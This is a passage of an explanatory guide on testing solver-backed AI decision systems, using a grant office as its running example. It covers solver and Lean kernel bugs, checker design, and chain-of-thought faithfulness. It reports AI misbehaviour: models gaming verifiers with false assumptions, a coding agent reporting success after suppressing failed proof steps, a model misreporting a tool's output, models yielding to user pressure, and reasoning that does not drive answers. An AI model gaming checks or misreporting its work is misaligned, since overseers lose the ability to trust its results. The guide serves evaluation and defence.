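| System and test | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Correct overall |
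|---|---|---|---|
| CPUNeSy with Seed, contracts | 93.0% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| CPUNeSy with DeepSeek, contracts | 79.9% | 88.7% | 70.9% |
| CPUNeSy with DeepSeek, medical calculations | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% |
| Solver without FOL-Proof, ProofWriter | 89.8% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| Solver with FOL-Proof, ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 25.5% |

The last two rows show how much coverage a system can lose when it avoids errors. FOL-Proof eliminated every wrong answer on ProofWriter, but the system then answered only 25.5 percent of the questions, because a single unconfirmed premise blocks the whole problem. On two other test sets, it answered 70.2 and 56.7 percent of the questions, again without an error. At 25.5 percent coverage, the grant office's clerks would still decide about 7,450 of its 10,000 applications a year.

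Developers can raise the overall share of correct answers by adding a fallback to an ordinary language model. When Li and colleagues did this for the medical calculations, DeepSeek's share rose from 63.5 to 90.4 percent. But only about 80 percent of the added answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent of the checked ones, so the system should label the added answers as unchecked.

"Correct overall" also counts every abstention as a failure, which is unfair when the file doesn't settle the matter. The office should therefore report coverage and answered accuracy, split into approvals and refusals, for files with a definite answer, and the share of abstentions for files without one. It should also check who the abstentions affect. If the system mostly abstains on letters from people who write poor English, those applicants will wait longest for a decision, even if every answer it gives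 is correct.

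## Testing the solver or proof checker

Even a perfect translation leads to a wrong decision if the solver makes a mistake. Solvers are large programs, and their developers change them all the time. *Z3*, the solver inside Logitext, had over 436,000 lines of code in 2020, and its rival CVC4 had over 238,000, according to *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). (SMT solvers handle arithmetic, text and other data as well as plain logic.)

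The original grant rule is small enough to test completely. For each of the 81 kinds of file, the solver checks whether the rule and the facts are consistent with Q, and whether they are consistent with ¬Q. The office can work out all 162 answers with a short program and compare them with the solver's. But a rulebook with 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion combinations, even if no fact is missing. For a rulebook that size, the office needs a way to confirm each verdict, or at least some evidence of how often the solver is wrong.

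### Which failures lead to wrong decisions

| What the solver does | Effect on the decision | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Says that statements cannot all be true when they can (a wrong "unsatisfiable") | A wrong approval or refusal that looks proved | Certificate |
| Says that statements can all be true when they cannot (a wrong "satisfiable") | A settled case looks open | Check the assignment of values |
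| Correctly says "satisfiable" but gives a faulty assignment | The verdict is right, but the example is wrong | Check the assignment of values |
| Crashes, runs out of time or returns "unknown" | No verdict | Send the file to a clerk |

Ana's approval depends on the solver answering "unsatisfiable" for ¬Q, and a refusal depends on the same answer for Q. Every definite decision therefore depends on the answer that is harder to check. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it can supply an assignment of values that a short program can confirm by substitution, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has no assignment to check. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page from a solver competition, warns that such an answer "is not reliable", because the organisers can only check whether another solver found a solution.

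If the solver wrongly returns "satisfiable", the error is fairly harmless only if the system checks both Q and ¬Q. If it checks only ¬Q and treats "satisfiable" as grounds for refusal, the same bug makes it turn Ana down.

Crashes and timeouts reduce a solver's coverage but don't make its other verdicts less reliable, so competitions count them separately from wrong answers. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the AUFLIA logic in the Unsat Core Track* (2025), cvc5 solved 1,229 of 1,249 problems and SMTInterpol solved 1,007, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. Both had an error score of zero, but SMTInterpol left 12 times as many problems unsolved.

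### Checking a certificate by hand

Suppose a solver reports that these three statements can't all be true:

1. x ∨ y
2. ¬x
3. ¬y

Suppose the three statements are (1) "x or y", (2) "not x" and (3) "not y". They could stand for "Ben is employed or over 65", "Ben is not employed" and "Ben is not over 65". The certificate is a single line, "contradiction, from 2, 3, 1". The checker looks up the statements in that order. Statement 2 makes x false, and statement 3 makes y false. Statement 1 requires at least one of them to be true, so the checker finds a contradiction and accepts the certificate.

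If we delete statement 3 from the problem and submit the same certificate, the checker must reject it, because the other two statements are both true when x is false and y is true. Making a valid certificate invalid in this way is an easy way to test a checker.

Longer certificates contain intermediate conclusions. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four statements, none of which fixes a value by itself:

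1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The certificate adds two lines:

5. x, from 1, 2
6. contradiction, from 5, 3, 4

To check line 5, the checker assumes the opposite, ¬x. Statement 1 then forces y to be true, which makes statement 2 false, so x must hold. For line 6, x is true, so statement 3 forces y to be true, which makes statement 4 false.

This format, LRAT, lists the statements that each step needs, so the checker doesn't have to search for them as it would with the older DRAT format. That keeps the checker small.

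Ana's certificate is just as short. The grant rule implies Q ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬O ∨ G, meaning that a resident over 65 qualifies if they don't already receive the grant. The facts R, O and ¬G, together with the assumption ¬Q, make all four parts false.

Arithmetic needs a different kind of proof step. Suppose a rule caps a household's wages w plus pension p at 1,000 a month, but the file records w ≥ 600 and p ≥ 500. The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results, and finds that w + p would have to be at least 1,100 and at most 1,000, which is impossible.

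### What still has to be trusted

Philipp describes a project in which AI agents wrote checkers for several kinds of solver, along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers are sound. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers and verified them with different tools. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers behind the verification of 20 software packages, including the checkers themselves. The verified LRAT checker ran as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out.

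The project found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from four solvers, including Z3, and soundness defects in three proof checkers. Another solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received. A checker therefore has to read the original problem, not the solver's copy.

The proofs don't cover some code, such as the programs that read input files and the lines that print the result. When Philipp's project deliberately swapped two exit commands in an earlier version of a checker, the altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command. A buyer can test for such faults by running damaged certificates through the whole installed system and confirming that the final output is a rejection.

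### What random testing has found in solvers

Most published evidence on solver bugs comes from fuzzing. The tool OpFuzz takes an existing formula, swaps one operator for another (a < 0 might become a > 0), and runs two solvers on the result. As with reworded questions, opposite answers show that one is wrong, but the test misses any mistake both solvers make.

OpFuzz has only 212 lines of code, yet in a year it led to 819 confirmed bugs. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas for newer solver features:

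| Testing tool | Solvers | Bugs | Wrong verdicts | Faulty assignments | Crashes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpFuzz, 2019–2020 | Z3 and CVC4 | 819 | 184 (22%) | 102 | 501 | 32 |
| Once4All, 2025 | Z3 and cvc5 | 45 | 4 (9%) | 6 | 35 | 0 |

(Developers confirmed 43 of the 45 Once4All bugs. The other two were duplicates.)

These percentages are shares of bugs, so they don't measure how often a solver gives a wrong verdict. Sun and colleagues generated about ten million formulas, and 727 of them, or roughly one in 14,000, triggered a bug of some kind. They designed the formulas to trigger bugs, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but nobody can calculate it from bug counts.

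Standard test problems would have missed most of these bugs. OpFuzz alters problems used in solver competitions, and the originals very rarely triggered a bug. In a sample of 1,000 problems, the altered versions ran 33.5 percent of Z3's lines of code, compared with 33.2 percent for the originals, so many of the bugs were probably in code that the standard problems had already run without exposing them. Three of the bugs that Once4All found in Z3 had been there for over six years.

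Text handling and nonlinear arithmetic (for example, multiplying two unknowns) accounted for about two thirds of the wrong verdicts that OpFuzz found in Z3. The grant rule needs neither. The office should keep both out of the rule and have an ordinary program compare names and dates before the case goes to the solver.

The supply of bugs has not run out. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, report 39 new ones in Z3 and cvc5, though they don't say how many caused wrong verdicts. In one, Z3 claimed that whole numbers a and b could satisfy

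12 = b · (a / 0.57936)

Multiplying out gives a · b = 6.95232, which is impossible if a and b are whole numbers. Z3 returned a faulty assignment with its answer, so substituting those values into the original constraints would have exposed the error.

### What verification bought a compiler

The best comparison between verified and ordinary software comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the team built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

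Csmith tested several compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The bugs it found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. Others came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction. Csmith found no bugs in the middle stages, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no miscompiled programs.

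CompCert also optimised less than its main rivals, which gave it fewer chances to go wrong, but the absence of bugs in exactly the verified stages is still strong evidence that the proof worked. It also suggests testing a verified checker hardest where it reads its input, where it reports its result, and where its proof relies on a description of something outside the checker.

### False proofs that Lean and Rocq accepted

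Proof assistants such as Lean try to keep the trusted part small. Most of Lean helps people write proofs, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks them. A bug elsewhere in Lean should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says in an interview (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*) that users need to trust only the kernel. They can also export a proof and check it with other programs.

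Proof checkers' kernels have bugs too. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents an independent checker, reports that developers introduced some soundness bugs when they extended Lean's kernel to make it faster. In 2026, AI models began to help people find such bugs much faster.

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

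A second proof checker helps only to the extent that its bugs differ from the first's. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes Lean's developers, who explain that the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped one check, and the nanoda checker skipped another. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

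The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for a sixth possible one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs. The same release stopped accepting old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could make Lean's results unsound.

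A bug outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual check marks beside an implausibly short proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

Lean is not unusual in having soundness bugs. The Coq project, now called Rocq, publishes a list of its critical bugs since version 8.0, some of them unfixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a soundness bug introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes another, which had no fix when the entry appeared. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

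None of this is a good reason to doubt the theorems AI systems proved in 2026. The three routes in the September release, for example, require deliberately constructed input, which an honest proof attempt is very unlikely to contain. But someone who receives a proof from a model can't assume the attempt was honest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

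### Why training a model against a checker raises the risk

A test set can show that a checker rejects ordinary mistakes, but this is little evidence that it will reject the mistakes of a model trained to get its output accepted. Such training rewards anything the checker accepts, including valid proofs, mistakes the checker misses, and proofs that pass only because someone configured the checker carelessly.

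Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million of the faulty proofs that a model writes by accident. The chance of at least one false acceptance in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.000001

Suppose a proof checker accepts one in a million of a model's faulty proofs, and call this rate p. A tester who tries 10,000 faulty proofs has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one accepted. Over 10 million faulty attempts in training, the chance that at least one is accepted is above 99.99 percent. Training then rewards that proof as if it were valid, so the model produces more like it and p rises. The tester's estimate of p may have been right for the original model, but it no longer applies.

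Models have taken such shortcuts in practice. Philipp cites an academic project in which a model learned to pass a program verifier by adding a false assumption. In an industrial case, a coding agent used an assumption to suppress failed proof steps, then reported success. GPT-5 similarly tended to add axioms in the translation tests described earlier. These models exploited what the checker permits, not a bug in its kernel. The 2026 Lean bugs show that models can help find kernel bugs too, but people were deliberately looking for them in at least the September cases, so they are stronger evidence of ability than of what a model does unprompted.

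The same thing can happen without anything resembling deception. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched for better solver settings. During the search, the solver returned faulty assignments in 6,661 runs, mostly under a few combinations of options. The system checked the assignments and never accepted a setting for a group of problems if that setting had produced a faulty assignment there. If it had scored settings on speed alone, it might have chosen some of the faulty ones.

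This risk depends on how the vendor trained the model. A model that only translates letters and has never received a reward from the solver has had little chance to learn the solver's mistakes. If the vendor did train the model against a checker, the office should ask which one and also use a different one. Ideally, the vendor would keep one checker out of training and track how often it rejects proofs that the training checker accepted. A rising rate would be a sign that the model is learning to exploit the training checker. The second checker is no longer an independent test if developers also reward the model for passing it.

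### Rechecking what a model submits

Lean's manual recommends progressively stronger checks, and each covers a gap in the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's ordinary check marks | Catches gaps and honest mistakes in the theorem's own proof | Unproved steps in earlier results that the theorem uses |
| A list of the axioms used | Reveals those unproved steps and any added assumptions | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
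| Replaying the stored proof through the kernel | Catches most theorems that bypassed it | Kernel bugs, and tricks that change what the statement means |
| Comparator, with several kernels | Compares the statement with a trusted copy, builds the proof in isolation and rechecks it | A bug that all the kernels share, or a mistake in the trusted copy |

Listing the axioms a proof depends on is quick and would expose many of the shortcuts above. Lean has three standard axioms, and any other name on the list needs an explanation. But a clean list is not enough, because neither of the Rocq bugs above shows up on Rocq's equivalent list. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a third case in which the list omits an unsafe step, though Rocq's standalone checker does reject that file.

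Comparator is Lean's tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Its strictest setting uses several independently written kernels, and Lean now comes with five, two of them verified. Comparator would not have been a complete defence in July, because the Collatz bug affected it too and the outdated version of nanoda accepted the same proof. The office would have to keep every checker up to date.

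The process around the checkers needs testing too. Philipp's project planted defects to see whether its safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep agents from changing specifications or hiding assumptions let some through in six places, which the project then fixed. Other projects could easily copy its rule that a separate agent must rerun every check from a clean start, because an agent's own report that its work passed doesn't count.

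If the grant office ever needs certificates, it should store each one with the formal problem it belongs to and the versions of the programs that checked it. When someone finds a bug in a checker, the office can recheck a year's 10,000 decisions with the corrected version and reopen only those that fail.

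## Testing whether the final answer follows the module's conclusion

The language model that writes the letter can get the decision wrong even when the module's verdict is correct. It might ignore the module and answer from its own reading of the file, or rework the case and use its own result instead. It might also repeat the verdict correctly and then contradict it ("Our system found that you meet every condition. We regret that we cannot award you the grant").

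### Why agreement with the verdict is weak evidence

Suppose the module is always right, and the model by itself would decide 95 percent of files correctly. A model that ignored the module completely would then write letters that match the verdict 95 percent of the time. Let a be the share of files on which the model would agree with the module anyway, and f the share of the other files on which it gives up its own answer. If it never abandons a verdict it agrees with,

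agreement = a + (1 − a) · f

With a = 0.95, raising f from 0 to 0.9 increases agreement only from 95 to 99.5 percent. The office benefits from the module only on the 500 applications a year that the model alone would get wrong, so the test should measure f rather than agreement.

The office can first ask the model for its own decision without showing it the verdict, then look only at files where the decision and the verdict differ. If too few files differ, the office can plant false verdicts in the test. If the model is given Ana's file with the false verdict ¬Q, it should write a refusal. A letter approving her would mean that the model is deciding the case itself. Ideally, the model would probably report the verdict as given and alert a clerk to the mismatch, so the office should count such alerts separately.

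### Five models reporting a verified verdict

Huang and Deng tested the reporting step directly. They describe the whole system as a chain:

q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

Here q is the question, φ its formal translation, v the solver's verdict, c the certificate and a the answer. The second v is the verdict after a checker has confirmed it. A fixed rule, ρ, gives the correct conclusion for each verdict. In the experiments, each question was whether a property held, and the solver looked for a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" meant that the property held and "satisfiable" meant that it failed. Everything before the last arrow was kept correct, so any error came from the reporting. The formulas had 8 or 10 variables, few enough to confirm each "unsatisfiable" verdict by trying every assignment.

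The study tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. When nothing in the prompt was misleading, four of the models reported every verdict correctly and Llama 3.1 8B reversed four verdicts. If the study's total of 240 reports covers all five models, as it seems to, Llama's error rate was about 8 percent (4 of 48). Even at the pooled rate of 4 in 240, the grant office would send about 170 wrong letters a year.

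Huang and Deng also report a 100 percent success rate for four models under neutral conditions, but the system delivered the checked verdict whatever the model wrote, so we can learn little about the models from this figure. The rate at which the models disagreed with the verdict under mild pressure is more useful. To apply this pressure, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand, said they were fairly sure of the opposite answer, and asked the model to double-check.

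| Model | Share of verified verdicts contradicted under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | No result (ran out of time) |

DeepSeek-R1 tried to rederive the verdict instead of reporting it and routinely used up its ten-minute limit, with or without the pressure. The other models may have reworked the problem badly or simply agreed with the user, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

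Applicants often write statements like this ("I have read the rule carefully and I am sure I qualify"), so the office should include them in its own tests. It shouldn't rely on these percentages, though. Each is based on about 40 cases, so even the 0 percent for gpt-oss-20b is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. Huang and Deng also tested no frontier models. The best current models probably reverse a one-word verdict less often than Llama 3.1 8B did, but their rate can't be estimated from this table.

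### Why an instruction to obey is not enough

The obvious remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to obey the module. A short dialogue from 1895 explains why this can't secure obedience by itself. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to make the Tortoise accept a simple argument from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
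- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks it to accept a further premise, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, then asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Achilles has to add another premise, D, and then another, and he is still adding premises months later.

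The grant office's prompt has the same structure:

- (A) The letter must state whatever the module concludes.
- (B) The module concludes that Ana qualifies.
- (Z) The letter must state that Ana qualifies.

A model's prompt can contain both an instruction to obey the module and the module's conclusion that the model should answer, and the model can still write a refusal. Adding a third sentence, which says that the model must answer if the first two are true, doesn't guarantee that it will, because the same process that failed to act on the first two has to act on the third.

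The usual solution is to distinguish a premise from a rule of inference. In the Hilbert calculus described earlier, "from 'if p then q' and p, conclude q" is an operation that the checker performs on the lines of the proof, not one of those lines. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, said that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

Unlike the Tortoise, a language model usually does what the prompt asks, so the instruction is still worth adding. When Huang and Deng placed hostile text in the input, a prompt that declared the verdict authoritative cut the share of reversed conclusions from 61 to 14 percent. Because of the regress, however, no wording of the instruction could reduce that share to zero.

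### How enforcement removes the error

Under enforcement, the system prints ρ(v) regardless of what the model wrote. Huang and Deng prove that the printed answer is always correct if the translation is faithful and the checker is sound. D(φ) denotes the true verdict on the formula φ.

1. The formula matches the question, so the correct answer is ρ(D(φ)).
2. The checker accepts only correct verdicts, so v = D(φ).
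3. The system prints ρ(v).
4. By step 2, ρ(v) is the same as ρ(D(φ)), which by step 1 is the correct answer.

These four lines contain nothing the model writes, so no mistake or pressure at the reporting step can change the result. When the model would have reported correctly, the answer stays the same.

For the original grant rule, ρ is a table with three rows. Q leads to an approval letter, ¬Q to a refusal, and an unsettled case to a request for the missing facts. The office should test all three rows, because if a programmer swapped the first two, every settled case would get the wrong letter.

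An office that prefers letters written by the model could have a program check each one before it goes out. What the program compares makes a large difference:

| What the program compares | Wrong letters it lets through |
|---|---|
| The verdict as the letter restates it, and the real verdict | Letters that restate the verdict correctly and then conclude the opposite |
| The letter's conclusion and the verdict as the letter restates it | Letters that get both wrong in a consistent way |
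| The letter's conclusion and ρ(v) | None, if the program reads the letter correctly |

Only the last comparison catches every reversal, and it requires the program to compute ρ(v). A program that can do that could print the answer itself, so Huang and Deng conclude that detecting every error is as hard as preventing every error. In practice, printing is easier, because a checker must also read the conclusion from the model's text. That was trivial for Huang and Deng, whose models had to end each report with two lines in a fixed format. Reading the conclusion from an ordinary letter ("you would have qualified had you applied in May") may take another language model, which can misread it.

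### What enforcement leaves open

Step 1 of the proof assumes a faithful translation, so enforcement will print the wrong answer if the formula has misplaced brackets.

It also protects only the part of the letter that the system prints. If the model adds a paragraph of explanation, Ana could receive the heading "Approved" above a paragraph explaining why the office turned her down. The office could use a template to build the explanation from the module's derivation ("You are over 65 and have lived here for two years"), but the explanation would be less warm and flexible.

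The verdict doesn't determine some answers. Suppose Ben, who is 40 and unemployed, asks what would have to change for him to qualify. The verdict ¬Q doesn't contain the answer, but the solver can find it by changing one fact at a time. It will find that a job would be enough, and the system can print that too. If Ben asks how to word an appeal, the solver can't help, so the model has to write the answer.

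For such questions, Huang and Deng prove that no perfect defence exists, because an attacker who controls the reporting step can choose the conclusion. They also say that no defence on the output can keep the rate of reversed answers below 100%. That is too strong as a prediction, because it describes an attacker who always succeeds, and their own models resisted many attacks. Without enforcement, the office loses the guarantee and has to measure an error rate, as it would for any other task it gives the model.

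### When a model overrides a correct tool

The same failure occurs without an attacker or a pushy user. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model when it came out in February 2026, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before calling the tool, and that this earlier result overrode the tool's output.

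In this case, the user got the right number but a false account of where it came from. If the module were sound, the same mechanism would do harm whenever the model's early answer was wrong. Someone reading the letter couldn't detect this, because the model would attribute its own answer to the module, so the office has to compare letters with the module's log.

A wrong answer memorised in training can have a similar effect. Anthropic also describes a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24, but training had rewarded 48. The model's written reasoning reached 24 several times, yet its final answer was 48. Anthropic saw this during training, not in ordinary pilot use. An office that trains a model on its old decisions could recreate those conditions, because some of the decisions will be clerks' mistakes, and the files containing those mistakes are good test cases.

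In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to run code while solving mathematics problems. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18 from its own reasoning. In every combination of four models and four test sets, at least 15 percent of the wrong answers were cases where the model overrode a correct result from the code. For a model that gets 60 percent of problems right, that is at least 6 percent of all problems.

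Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting an instruction. Their system computes the model's confidence in the code it wrote, as the geometric mean of its highest token probability at each position:

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence C is above a threshold, the system prompts the model to accept the tool's result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. Checking confidence makes sense here because code can run correctly and still be wrong for the problem, just as a solver can return the correct result for the wrong formula.

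Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found almost the opposite behavior. They first asked small open models 542 factual questions, then asked again with a tool result that the researchers had made either correct or incorrect. This kind of test measures f because it records the model's own answer beforehand. The four instruction-tuned models followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1 percent of cases where they had been wrong and the tool was right, but kept their own answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases where they had been right and the tool was wrong.

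The difference may arise because the models had pages of their own reasoning to weigh against the tool's output in the mathematics tests, but only a half-remembered fact in *MemToC*. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and Xu and colleagues looked mainly at wrong answers. If the guess is right, a reasoning model that has already reached a decision on Ben's case through its own reasoning will be harder to overrule than a model that has only read his file.

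Training a model to resist wrong tool outputs can also make it resist correct ones. After one kind of fine-tuning, Mistral 7B kept its correct answer against a wrong tool output in 53.4 percent of cases, up from 10.9 percent, but the share of cases in which it followed a correct output fell from 86.0 to 57.9 percent. This makes such training a poor choice for a verified module, and the office would do better to have the reporting step accept the module's conclusion and to look for wrong verdicts at the translation step.

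### Rules that contradict what the model learned

A module may give the model a rule to apply instead of a finished verdict. The model then has to use the rule's definitions even where they differ from ordinary usage. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a complete set of formal rules for a programming language and asked for the final values of the variables in small programs. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that 7 + 2 equaled 5. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from a rare ancient script, which have no familiar meaning.

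| Model and programs | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini, short programs | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, short programs | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, long programs | 51% | 14% | 23% |

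The last column is a useful control, because a model that couldn't follow unfamiliar rules at all should do badly there too. Most models did much better with strange symbols than with swapped ones, and most could match the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly. They did worse with swapped symbols because the new rules conflicted with what "+" normally means. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned in steps, it scored 78 percent with the usual meanings and 2 percent with the swapped ones.

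Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a model can learn to put the supplied rules first, at least in programs of about 20 lines. In programs of about 800 lines, the swap lowered its score by 43 points. Newer models probably do better than these 2025 models, but the office can easily run its own version of the test. Suppose the town defines "employed" as working at least 20 hours a week. Ben takes a job for ten hours a week, and the module correctly returns ¬E. The tester should check whether the model's letter says that Ben works too few hours or calls him unemployed even though he has a job.

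*Task Matters* (2025) suggests that simple reporting is safer than applying a rule. All the models in that study did worse when they had to give answers that contradicted what they had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge. Writing "Q" in a letter as "you qualify" is close to such a task. A designer should therefore let the module finish the reasoning and pass on a conclusion that leaves the model as little as possible to interpret.

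### Chain of thought as a weaker module

Many products have no solver and let people inspect the model's written reasoning instead. A chain of thought could serve as a weak module if the answer depended on the written steps and the steps supported the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates these conditions. A model's answer might depend heavily on a remark that Ana deserves help, even though the remark doesn't support the conclusion that she qualifies. A model might also write a perfect four-step proof of its answer that had no effect on that answer.

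Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning steps by altering the steps and then asking for the answer. They can cut the chain short, insert a mistake, or replace the whole text with dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced these tests and found that dependence varied a great deal between tasks and was not strongly related to how much the chain improved accuracy.

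*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the cutting test. If q is the question, a the answer and r₁ to rₙ the steps, the score for step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "qualifies" a probability of 0.96 after all four of Ana's steps and 0.48 after only the first two. The score for step 3 is log(0.96/0.48) ≈ 0.69, so the last two steps affect the answer. If the probability were instead 0.95 after two steps, the score would be about 0.01, because the last two steps would barely change the probability.

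In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after every sentence. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 26B often reached this jump after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Much of the later text looked like careful rechecking but had little effect on the answer.

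The researchers then changed 20 percent of the numbers in chains written by gpt-oss-20b. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the jump, and in 95 percent when they came after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because for the early changes the researchers also deleted the rest of the chain, where the model might have caught the error. For the late changes, they left the early part intact. They kept only chains that had clearly raised the model's confidence, so the results don't cover questions the model could answer without reasoning.

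*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from nine models. At each step, the study measured the model's leaning towards the correct answer from its internal vectors and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two matched on 61.9 percent of steps. A mismatch is not necessarily a fault, since a person may also see the answer before finishing the explanation. The stronger evidence is that replacing the text of steps after the model had settled on an answer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

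So an auditor who reads a long chain of thought can't assume that the doubts and double-checks in it affected the final answer. The early steps often did, but the chain is still far from a module whose conclusion determines the answer.

### What the editing tests can and can't tell

The result of editing a reasoning step can be ambiguous. If the tester changes "Ana is 70" to "Ana is 60" in the reasoning, Ana's file is still in the prompt with the correct age. If the model still approves her, its answer may not depend on the reasoning, or it may have properly corrected the error using the file. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested the effects of corrupting both the reasoning and the input. Corrupting claims about a molecule in the reasoning changed 5.1 percent of 669 answers, while corrupting the same kind of information in the input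 changed 41.3 percent. The answers evidently depended more on the molecule given in the input than on the models' own descriptions of it.

The steps can even belong to a different problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. The models learned to write irrelevant solutions but still answered 82 percent of new problems correctly. Accuracy was nearly perfect on problems of up to four operations but fell to 20 percent at fifteen. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the chain of thought before it is valid, especially for short problems such as the grant rule.

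Tests that replace the reasoning with dots have become harder to interpret since 2023, when the original tests found that dots gave no benefit over answering immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that such filler now improves accuracy across tasks and models, up to a certain length. A model may be using the extra positions for computation that nobody can read. Even if its answer stays the same after the replacement, it may still have needed that computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots, which leaves fewer positions for such computation.

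These tests also make bad training targets. According to *CRoS* (2026), rewarding a model when its answer changes after a cut to its reasoning encourages it to write less informative reasoning, which leaves more of the answer to guesswork, so any cut can change it. Rewarding the model when its answer changes after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning discourages exploration and self-correction. A vendor who reports a high faithfulness score should say whether the model was trained on that score.

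### Giving the model the verdict in a fresh request

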